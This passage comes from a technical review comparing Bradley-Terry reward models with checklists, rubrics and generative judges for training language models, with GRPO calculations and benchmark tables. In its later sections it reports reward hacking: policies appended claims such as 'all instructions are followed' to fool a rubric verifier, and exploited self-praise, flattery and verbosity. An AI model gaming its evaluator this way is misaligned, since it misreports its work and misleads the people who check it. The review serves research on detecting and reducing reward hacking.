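These experiments mainly used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. Unlike RLOO, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes most of the direct effect of low variance. If a GRPO group contains each response in the four-response example once, the division turns the covariance into a correlation, which is 1 for A and 0.2 for B. True quality then rises five times as fast with A, the accurate reward model, as with B, whereas without the division it rose 20 times as fast with B as with A.

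Razin and colleagues also used GRPO to test whether different policies need different reward models, and report that their theory's conclusions carry over. But the best reward model could depend on the policy for reasons other than reward variance, such as how well the reward model ranks that policy's responses. Under GRPO, how widely the scores are spread matters much less than whether the differences between them reflect quality.

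GRPO's division also enlarges errors in the scores, which can still produce a plateau. Let the true quality of a policy's responses to one prompt have standard deviation s, and add an independent error with standard deviation 1 to each score. After the division, the rate of improvement is roughly proportional to

s² / √(s² + 1).

| Spread of true quality (s) | Correlation of score with quality | Rate of improvement, relative to s = 1 |
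|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

True quality improves about 70 times more slowly at s = 0.1 than at s = 1. Even with a perfect reward, it would improve 10 times more slowly, because favouring the best response gains less when all the responses are nearly equal. The reward model's errors cause the remaining slowdown, a factor of about 7. If those errors consistently inflate the scores of responses with some feature, such as greater length, the proxy reward can keep rising while true quality improves this slowly.

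This mechanism doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. A language model judge with errors of the same size would cause the same slowdown. The calculation assumes that errors stay the same size as the responses become more alike, but similar responses may share some errors, which would cancel when the responses are compared.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of reward models with a more detailed alternative, which breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions. For a request to use the word "dense" in a sentence, the questions are whether the text contains the word and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence.

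The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For each, they generated responses of varying quality and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to list the ways a response could fail. This produced a checklist with a weight for each item. In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers gave every checklist an extra item that requires a direct answer in a suitable tone.

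They then sampled two responses to each instruction from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each response on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged these scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item reliably, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They preferred the response with the higher weighted average over all items. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the policy on them with DPO.

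For two baselines, the researchers instead used a reward model, either Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B or ArmoRM, to choose the preferred responses, and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gap. Another baseline used the same 72-billion-parameter judge and 25 scores per response, but no checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
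| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench, share of requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist scored best on all three instruction-following benchmarks. The Skywork reward model scored best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which measure general helpfulness, even after corrections for style and length. The reward model therefore worked well for teaching what judges like overall but poorly for teaching exact constraints, as one would expect if an overall preference carries little information about each constraint.

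In the two IFEval rows, the Skywork-trained policy lost 4.5 points under strict marking but gained 0.8 under loose marking, which ignores a response's opening and closing lines and some font formatting. Much of the loss therefore probably came from introductions, sign-offs or bold text that broke a constraint the rest of the response had met.

Formatting doesn't explain everything, though. On FollowBench's content constraints, training with Skywork lowered the policy's score from 60.0% to 52.8%, while training with the checklist raised it to 66.4%. On format constraints, where the policy also started at 60.0%, Skywork raised the score to 62.7% and the checklist raised it to 64.0%.

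The study also gives an example of oversensitivity, in which Skywork scored two correct sentences containing "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. But the checklist's advantage was specific to the constraints it covered. Skywork and ArmoRM were more accurate than the checklist on most of RewardBench. On safety, Skywork scored 93.0% and the checklist 71.4%.

### How much of the gain came from the checklist?

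The comparison that uses the same judge throughout is cleaner than the one with the reward models. Adding a checklist and programmed checks to that judge raised the FollowBench score from 70.3% to 75.3% and the InFoBench score from 76.1% to 84.1%. Without the programs, the FollowBench score was still 73.8%, so most of the gain on that benchmark seems to come from asking the judge about each requirement separately.

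The quality of the checklist also mattered. When the 72-billion-parameter model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, without sample responses, the trained policy scored 69.5% on strict IFEval, which is below its score before training and about the same as with ArmoRM. Its FollowBench score still rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%. Splitting a reward into parts doesn't reliably help if the parts miss the ways responses fail.

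Checklist training also didn't beat every alternative when the starting model had no instruction tuning. On FollowBench, it raised that model's score from 38.8% to 51.7%, while training the model to imitate example responses raised it to 55.8%.

The comparison with reward models is less conclusive. The checklist method used a 72-billion-parameter judge, while the reward models had 27 and 8 billion parameters, different base models, and training data that the researchers didn't control. The policy was a Qwen model, and the reward models were built on Gemma and Llama. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can hurt PPO, though nobody has established that it affects DPO in the same way. Each method also selected its own 40% of the pairs, so the policies learned from different prompts as well as different labels.

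Small differences in the table may be noise. The researchers noted moderate variation between trained models on IFEval, where the checklist improved the strict score by 0.1 points. The results also can't show when a proxy reward or benchmark score levels off during reinforcement learning, because the policies were trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The researchers left reinforcement learning with checklists to future work.

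### What a matched comparison would need

To test whether Bradley-Terry rewards cause the plateau, researchers would need to build two rewards from the same responses, base model and judge. One would learn from overall preferences, and the other from judgments of each requirement. The researchers would then train the same policy with each reward, using the same algorithm and prompts, and track the proxy reward, constraint satisfaction and overall quality. Very few studies come close to this. The checklist study keeps the policy and initial prompts the same, but not the judges or the final pairs.

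Even if the second reward performed better, that wouldn't show that the Bradley-Terry formula was the problem, because judgments of each requirement contain more information than one overall preference. A further test would fit a separate Bradley-Terry score to each requirement. If these scores performed as well as the second reward, the problem would be combining everything into one preference.

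The training method can also limit progress, even when the information about constraints is the same. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same instruction-tuned model with DPO and with GRPO, using the same prompts and programmed checks. DPO reached 76.9% on IFEval and GRPO reached 85.8%. The scores were closer on IFBench, at 25.2% for DPO and 28.6% for GRPO. The DPO pairs came from five other models, while GRPO used the policy's own responses, so the difference may reflect the source of the responses as much as the algorithm.

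In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, performance plateaued even when the reward model ranked responses better. The reward models that suited the policy produced about equally good results despite their different RewardBench 2 scores. Training the same starting policy with DPO on the same preference data gave an average of 60.3 on nine tasks, and none of these reward models led to a much better result. The average covers much more than instruction following, but the similar results suggest that the preference data or the policy sets a limit that a more accurate reward model of the same kind would not remove.

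## Is the Bradley-Terry formula itself to blame?

Critics of Bradley-Terry reward models may be blaming any of four things: the logistic formula, labels that only compare two responses, the use of a single score, or the training examples. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one and keep the rest the same. The few experiments that come close to this mostly suggest that the cause is something other than the formula.

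### Does a reward model need the formula?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If r is a response's true value and s is its score, they call the scores order consistent when, for any two responses of unequal value,

(s(A) − s(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

The scores can then be any increasing function of the true value, and best-of-N still picks the best response. The Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to get such scores.

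However, reinforcement learning needs the gaps between scores to be right, as well as their order. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three responses the same way as scores of 0, 1 and 5, but GRPO turns the first set into advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the second into −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Training therefore pushes against the middle response only with the second set.

As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to look at one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The loss for a pair is

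loss = −log σ(s(chosen)) − log σ(−s(rejected)),

which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's separately. The drawback is that an excellent response that loses to a slightly better one counts as a loser, just as a bad response does. The Bradley-Terry loss would adjust only the gap between the two.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from two public datasets. They used existing reward models to provide the true values and simulate labels, with between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. They then used each new reward model to pick one of 500 responses. The classifiers usually picked better responses, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which would mean that about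 16% of labels went against the majority view if all the pairs had been equally close.

The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the classifiers' better performance doesn't show that the formula is at fault. The chance that a label was correct was σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in true value and β sets how careful the annotator is. The classifiers presumably did better because noise affected them less. Their advantage also may not carry over to practice, because the experiment used small models trained on fixed numerical summaries of the text, whereas developers normally retrain the whole language model.

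### Ratings or comparisons?

The HelpSteer2 data allow a closer test, because they contain both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of label separately. They used regression for the ratings, minimising the squared difference between the model's score and the annotators' rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Training method | RewardBench average | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
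|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| The same, starting from the regression model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Plain Bradley-Terry scores 1.5 points below regression. Weighting each pair by preference strength closes most of that gap without changing the logistic function, so the gap came mainly from information that the plain labels leave out. The researchers similarly concluded that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded.

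Ratings do have one advantage over weighting. A 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so developers can use the scores to filter responses to different prompts. They can't do this with the scores of the researchers' best Bradley-Terry model, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

### A more general formula

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. If p(k) is the probability that the chosen response deserves rating k, and q(j) is the probability that the rejected one deserves rating j, then

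P(chosen preferred) = Σₖ p(k) × Σ_{j<k} q(j),

which is the chance that the chosen response has the higher rating. Bradley-Terry is a special case of the continuous version, in which the quality of every response follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of the same shape.

The general version can represent disagreement. It can distinguish a response that certainly deserves a 6 from one that is equally likely to deserve a 3 or a 9, which a single score can't do. But the method scores each response by its average rating, which is 6 for both, so a policy trained on these scores would learn nothing about the disagreement.

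When the researchers put the Bradley-Terry loss back into their 32-billion-parameter model, its benchmark results fell by 1.1 to 2.1%, a small but consistent drop. Changing the base model shifted results by a similar amount. Their 72-billion-parameter model averaged 73.1 across four benchmarks, unexpectedly lower than the 32-billion one's 74.2.

Other changes to the formula have done worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several reward models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The standard Bradley-Terry version averaged 71.2 across seven benchmarks, and every version with a modified loss scored lower. One that predicts a range of possible scores averaged 65.0, although it scored slightly higher than the standard version on the original RewardBench. The researchers caution that the comparison covers just one family of models.

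### Preferences that go in a circle

Some preferences can't fit any set of scores. Suppose a judge compares three responses in pairs and prefers whichever response in each pair is better on at least two of three criteria: accuracy, brevity and tone.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores that matched these choices would need s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which is impossible. Changing the logistic curve doesn't help, because the contradiction comes from giving each response one number.

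If the judge follows this pattern two-thirds of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693. A model that could predict two-thirds for each pair would have an average loss of 0.637.

General preference models can represent the cycle by giving each response several numbers. *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations* (2024) gives each response a vector. With two numbers per response, the score for preferring A to B is

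a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

which changes sign if A and B swap places. Picture three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The score for each arrow against the next is 0.866 times the squared length. If the squared length is 0.8, the score is 0.693, and the logistic function turns this into the required two-thirds.

A policy may gain little from this extra flexibility. GRPO needs one reward per response, and the natural choice is the response's average chance of beating the others in its group. In the cycle, A beats B two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time, so its average is one half, and the same is true of B and C. All three responses therefore get equal rewards, as they would under Bradley-Terry. Less symmetrical cycles could lead to different rewards.

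It is also unclear how often cycles occur. A typical preference dataset compares each response only once, so it can't directly contain a cycle. A labeller who ranks several responses at once can't produce one either. Skywork V2's developers expected cycles mainly in subjective or controversial pairs, which made up roughly a quarter of their data. Cycles seem especially unlikely to explain a plateau in instruction following. If a judge counts how many requirements each response meets, the count is a score, and preferences based on a score can't form a cycle.

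### Annotators who want different things

A single score can mislead even when every annotator is consistent. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied "hidden context", anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as their expertise. They proved that with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others.

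Suppose users ask for help with a program, and the possible answers are code alone (A), code with a short explanation (B) and code with a long tutorial (C). Experts, who are 60% of the annotators, prefer A to B and B to C. Beginners, the other 40%, prefer B to C and C to A.

| Comparison | True share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
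| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. Most annotators prefer A to B, but the reward model ranks B higher because B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. Without C, A would score 0.41 points higher than B. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

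B may be a sensible compromise, but the reward model would rank it first even for an expert, unless the prompt gives some sign of the user's expertise. A different S-shaped curve probably wouldn't change the order, since B would still win the most comparisons. Recording who the annotators are or what they value might change it.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried adding information about what makes a response good. They trained one network with two output layers, one that gives a Bradley-Terry score and one that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings.

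Joint training improved the Bradley-Terry score even when the researchers ignored the separate ratings after training. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench average rose from 68.2 to 72.8 with a large training set and from 64.2 to 71.0 with a smaller one. When they trained policies with PPO on prompts like those in the reward model's training data, the gold reward eventually fell with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model but kept rising with the jointly trained one. Joint training also did better on unfamiliar prompts, although an ordinary reward model based on a stronger 7-billion-parameter network showed no clear reward hacking there either.

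These policies still learned from a single Bradley-Terry score, so neither the formula nor the single score made over-optimisation unavoidable. The difference was in the information used to train the network. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the jointly trained model had extra labels, and the same 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward throughout.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the average predicted rating is at least c × (Bradley-Terry score) − ε for some constants c and ε. The theorem adds little to the experiments, because it assumes that the hidden states have limited size. Both scores are therefore bounded, and any two bounded scores satisfy the inequality if ε is large enough.

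### Pairs and verdicts that teach too little

The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of loss. Sun and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and trained reward models on either the two middle-ranked responses or the best and the worst. Those trained on the middle pairs often failed to pick better responses. Pairs drawn at random were about as close in quality as the middle pairs, so ordinary sampling may produce many comparisons that do little to improve a reward model.

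Their remedy was to compare responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. If response quality is normally distributed and annotators follow the logistic formula, 67.5% of labels are correct when the variance in quality is 1, and 84.3% when it is 10. Comparisons across prompts improved the reward models, especially where responses to the same prompt were similar. But reward models supplied all the labels, and people might find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer about taxes.

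Verdicts alone also provide too little training signal when the reward model doesn't use Bradley-Terry. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* used two reward models that write critiques, each to train a copy of the same policy with GRPO. The first had earned rewards only for correct verdicts, and the second also for matching human critiques. Four language model judges preferred the policy trained with the second model in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%, with the rest tied. The preferred policy also wrote shorter responses, so a bias toward longer responses doesn't explain the result.

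### Better data with the same loss

The strongest evidence that data matter comes from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama models. V1 and V2 use the same loss, but V1 averages 69.1 across seven benchmarks and V2 averages 85.8.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by language models. The developers began with the 80,000 pairs from V1 and improved the data in eight rounds. In each round:

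1. Human annotators checked a set of pairs, using search engines for factual claims and running code to see whether it worked.
2. The developers trained a Bradley-Terry model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it against the human labels.
3. For each pair that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer, such as two when the model was 75% confident.
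4. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

This produced about a million pairs. The developers then used the resulting reward models to filter the remaining millions automatically, and used language models to relabel doubtful cases. They kept 26 million pairs.

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the starting data did not improve the model. But in an early version of the project, a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

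The model improved much more when people checked the labels more carefully. In a test limited to the first round, the starting model averaged 71.0. Adding pairs that annotators had judged by reading alone raised the average to 71.4. Giving the annotators a description of what a good response to each prompt should contain raised it to 72.1, and also giving them search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. In a related test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

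The developers also reversed the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and added those pairs back. The average rose from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. The developers did not check the reversed labels by hand, so some of these may be wrong too.

### Do the training data resemble the tests?

Training data that resemble a benchmark can raise a reward model's score on it without making the model better in general. Skywork V2's developers removed every pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. They later searched the responses too, for runs as short as five, and found no real overlap. Such searches don't detect reworded versions of the same question.

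Training data can also resemble a benchmark because the same judge labelled both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork V1 model on RewardBench's harder chat section. On the parts with human labels, the two scored within about 2 points of each other. On the parts where GPT-4 supplied the labels, Skywork scored 11 to 19 points higher. Its training data included pairs judged by GPT-4, so it may have learned GPT-4's preferences. Language models also labelled much of the V2 data, and the reference ratings in RMB come from GPT-4.

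RewardBench 2 is a better check because most of its prompts were new. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved on this test, from 71.8 to 84.1. This 12.3-point gain is smaller than its 28-point gain on RM-Bench, but the tests differ in difficulty as well as in how familiar their prompts are.

The base model accounts for some of the improvement. Trained on the same 26 million pairs with the same loss, a reward model based on Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3, compared with 85.8 for the Llama version. On precise instruction following, the Qwen version scored 49% and the Llama version 66%. The jump from V1 to V2 therefore shows how well Bradley-Terry can do with good data, but the same data may not work as well with a different base model.

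### Reward models that write before they judge

Generative reward models write out an assessment before they judge, so they could catch errors that a single reading would miss. DeepSeek trained a generative model and a Bradley-Terry model, each with 27 billion parameters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists the results.

| Test | Bradley-Terry | Generative (DeepSeek-GRM) |
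|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| Human votes on chatbot responses | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| Questions with checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

The generative model leads by 1.3 points on average, but by only 0.2 when RewardBench is excluded. It does worse on questions with checkable answers, even though writing out the reasoning should help most there. The average rises to 72.8 when DeepSeek has the generative model judge each response repeatedly and uses another model to filter out poor judgements. Skywork V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama model averages 85.9 on the same four tests.

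Generative models may gain more from size than Bradley-Terry models do. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared reward models on seven benchmarks. One generative model, RM-R1, improved from 57.6% with 7 billion parameters to 70.4% with 32 billion. Skywork V1, a Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters, scored 68.7%, and another with 70 billion scored 71.8%. The researchers concluded that models that only return scores benefit little from size. But the two Bradley-Terry models came from different developers, and the comparison left out Skywork V2, whose Qwen versions improved from an average of 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 with 8 billion.

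There is better evidence that more reasoning helps a given model. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify correct answers to difficult questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at its low reasoning setting, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. Skywork V2 8B scored 80.0% overall. It beat o3-mini at the high setting on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) but lost on coding (78.6% to 100%). Reasoning seems to help more when a judge can work out the answer than when it has to know a fact. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and current models would probably do better.

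The extra accuracy takes much more computing. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues estimate that a Bradley-Terry score takes about as much computing as generating one token, while a written justification can take hundreds of tokens. A GRPO group of eight responses contains 28 pairs. At 300 tokens per comparison, judging every pair would take 8,400 tokens for each prompt, compared with the equivalent of eight tokens for Bradley-Terry. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* needed only about half as many comparisons because it used a knockout tournament in which a response drops out after two losses. DeepSeek-GRM can also score responses individually.

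### Which explanations survive?

A weak result that looks like the reward model's fault can come from the training algorithm. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used one Bradley-Terry reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with two algorithms. PPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6, while a version of RLOO raised it to 85.0. The RLOO-trained policy wrote longer responses, which may have raised its score with the GPT-4 Turbo judge. Still, if the researchers had tried only PPO, the reward model would have seemed able to improve the policy only slightly.

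The logistic curve is unlikely to be the main cause of reward hacking or plateaus. Replacing it usually changes benchmark results by a few points at most, and sometimes makes them worse, while better data raised one base model's average score by almost 17 points. The loss does contribute to the problem, because with only one label per pair it keeps widening score gaps that should stay small. Developers can reduce this effect by using labels for ties and preference strength while keeping the logistic function.

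There is a much stronger case for blaming the training data than the formula, because many labels are wrong and a label that records only which of two similar responses is better contains little information. The use of a single score is still a plausible cause when annotators want different things. For instruction following, a single score could in principle represent how many requirements a response meets, but a reward model trained on overall preferences has to infer those requirements from labels that don't specify them.

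## Do rubrics and programmed checks do better?

Developers can avoid inferring requirements from overall preferences by writing them down. A rubric lists the criteria for one prompt, and a language model called the verifier checks a response against each of them. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a programmed check as the special case with a single criterion.

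*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, states that checklists consistently outperform reward models that return one score. The checklist study supports this for instruction following, but the reward models it tested did better on general helpfulness. A comparison on medical questions is less favourable to rubrics, or at least to first drafts of them.

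### How a new criterion breaks a tie

Zhang and colleagues traced reward hacking to errors in scoring the best responses, and then tried to write rubrics to distinguish those responses. One of their prompts describes a young girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, who now has chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a blood clot behind the eyes, and call it an emergency.

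GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric with nine criteria, weighted from 1 to 3 and worth 20 points in total. Both answers scored 18, missing only the 2 points for advising the reader to seek medical care. GPT-4.1 then compared the two answers and expanded the rubric to 12 criteria worth 27 points. One new criterion gives 2 points for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and another gives 1 point for discussing which other nerves the clot may affect. Only the first answer earned points from the verifier for either of these.

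| Rubric | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 18/20 = 0.90 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Refined | 25/27 = 0.93 | 22/27 = 0.81 |

Like reward clustering, the first rubric ignores differences in wording but also gives the same reward to answers that differ in a way a doctor would care about. The refined rubric separates these answers for a stated medical reason, which anyone can inspect and dispute.

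In the most thorough version of the method, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 16 strong models. They scored the answers with the current rubric, had GPT-4.1 revise it to separate the top two, and repeated this over four pairs. The answers have to come from other models because the policy being trained rarely produces any this good. A Bradley-Terry model trained on them may learn to reward those models' style. A rubric should be less prone to this because it rewards only what its criteria mention.

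### Rubrics against a Bradley-Terry model

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts using GRPO with different rewards. GPT-4.1 then compared the resulting policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The researchers also tested the policies on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
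|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
| Bradley-Terry, on-policy pairs | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Bradley-Terry, pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Bradley-Terry, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.3032 |
| First-draft rubrics | 21.7% | 0.3004 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.3163 |
| Rubrics refined with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.3348 |
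| The same, with answers from 16 models | 34.4% | 0.3513 |

The Bradley-Terry model trained on the policy's own responses beat the first-draft rubrics by 5 points on win rate and roughly matched them on HealthBench. Rubrics clearly beat it on both measures only after several rounds of refinement, and much of the benefit came from the strong answers that GPT-4.1 used to improve the rubrics.

The Bradley-Terry models could probably have been better. They were trained on at most 10,000 pairs, while Skywork V2 used 26 million, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such models improve with larger and more varied datasets. They were also trained for ten passes through the pairs instead of the usual one. The reward models were built on Llama and the policy on Qwen, and this kind of mismatch hurt PPO in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

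GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the Bradley-Terry pairs and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The researchers used one model for all three tasks so that disagreements between judges would not obscure the effect of the rubrics. The win rates therefore measure how well each reward passed on GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from medical quality. HealthBench is a more independent test, and the best rubrics also scored highest on it.

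Even the refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of close pairs. When both responses came from Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with first-draft rubrics to 47.9% with the refined version used to train the best policy. Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. If a quarter of the pairs had tied, for example, the refined rubrics would have agreed with GPT-4.1 on 64% of the rest. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement was 69.8%.

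*Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring one response at a time by adding up points limits how finely a rubric can distinguish between responses. Its judge instead compares two responses directly, using criteria adapted to them. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) also wrote criteria after seeing both responses. Their judges scored 81 to 83% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, while five reward models that return a single score got 45 to 54%. Their comparison did not include Skywork V2, which reaches 86.5% with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They also found much redundancy in existing rubrics. Removing up to three criteria from each training example and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

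Refining the rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. In longer runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained with first-draft rubrics, or with rubrics refined on one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with rubrics refined on four varied pairs declined much later.

### When partial credit is worse

He et al., who built AdvancedIF, used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick on complex instructions. Their method, RIFL, fine-tunes one copy of the model to write rubrics and another to verify responses. The verifier first learns to imitate experts' judgments, and is then rewarded for matching them in reinforcement learning. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with experts rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini.

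The trained policy passed 58.1% of AdvancedIF, up from 51.4%. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3, while IFEval stayed at about 90. Nobody trained a policy with a Bradley-Terry model for comparison. RIFL shows that rubric training can improve complex instruction following, but not that it works better than training with a good reward model.

RIFL's reward is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The researchers also tried a reward equal to the share of criteria met.

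| Reward | Single prompts | Earlier instructions in a conversation | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The overall result suggests that finer rewards are not always better. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why. Suppose four responses meet 5, 6, 7 and 8 of eight criteria. With fractional rewards, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training also reinforces the response that fails one criterion. With all-or-nothing rewards, the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so training reinforces only the response that meets all eight. All-or-nothing rewards also match AdvancedIF's scoring, which gives no credit for meeting only some of the criteria.

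A policy can learn from a strict reward only if some of its responses meet all the criteria. If only 5% do, 66% of groups of eight responses contain no success, and every response in those groups gets the same reward. Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half of AdvancedIF, so it had less of this problem than a weak policy would.

The results are also uneven. The fractional reward did 8 points better on conversations with earlier instructions, but on single prompts it left the policy 11 points worse than before training. He et al. suggest that errors in checking individual criteria make the fractional reward noisier. They also tried an equal mixture of the two rewards. They reported an average of 55.7 for it, but its three category scores average 52.8, so the mixture may have done worst of all.

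### Responses that declare their own success

In early RIFL experiments, the policy learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier into passing its responses. When a teacher asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, one policy wrote the jokes, explained how they met the requirements, revised one, and repeated the whole set.

He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric: the response must be free of oddities such as long self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, but they support the claim with examples instead of measurements. Fine-tuning the verifier also helped.

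Neither measure made the verifier reliable at counting. One prompt asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with at most five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the ordinary verifier appended several rewrites described as fixing the punctuation. The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier wrote a clean invitation. The researchers present this as the better result, but the invitation contains nine exclamation marks, an error that a short program would have caught.

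*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a test system with known biases planted in the judge to study how policies come to exploit them. It lists self-praise, flattery and verbosity as typical exploits of rubric rewards. Policies exploit much the same weaknesses in Bradley-Terry models, which is unsurprising when a language model reads the response in both cases.

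### Judges that give credit too easily

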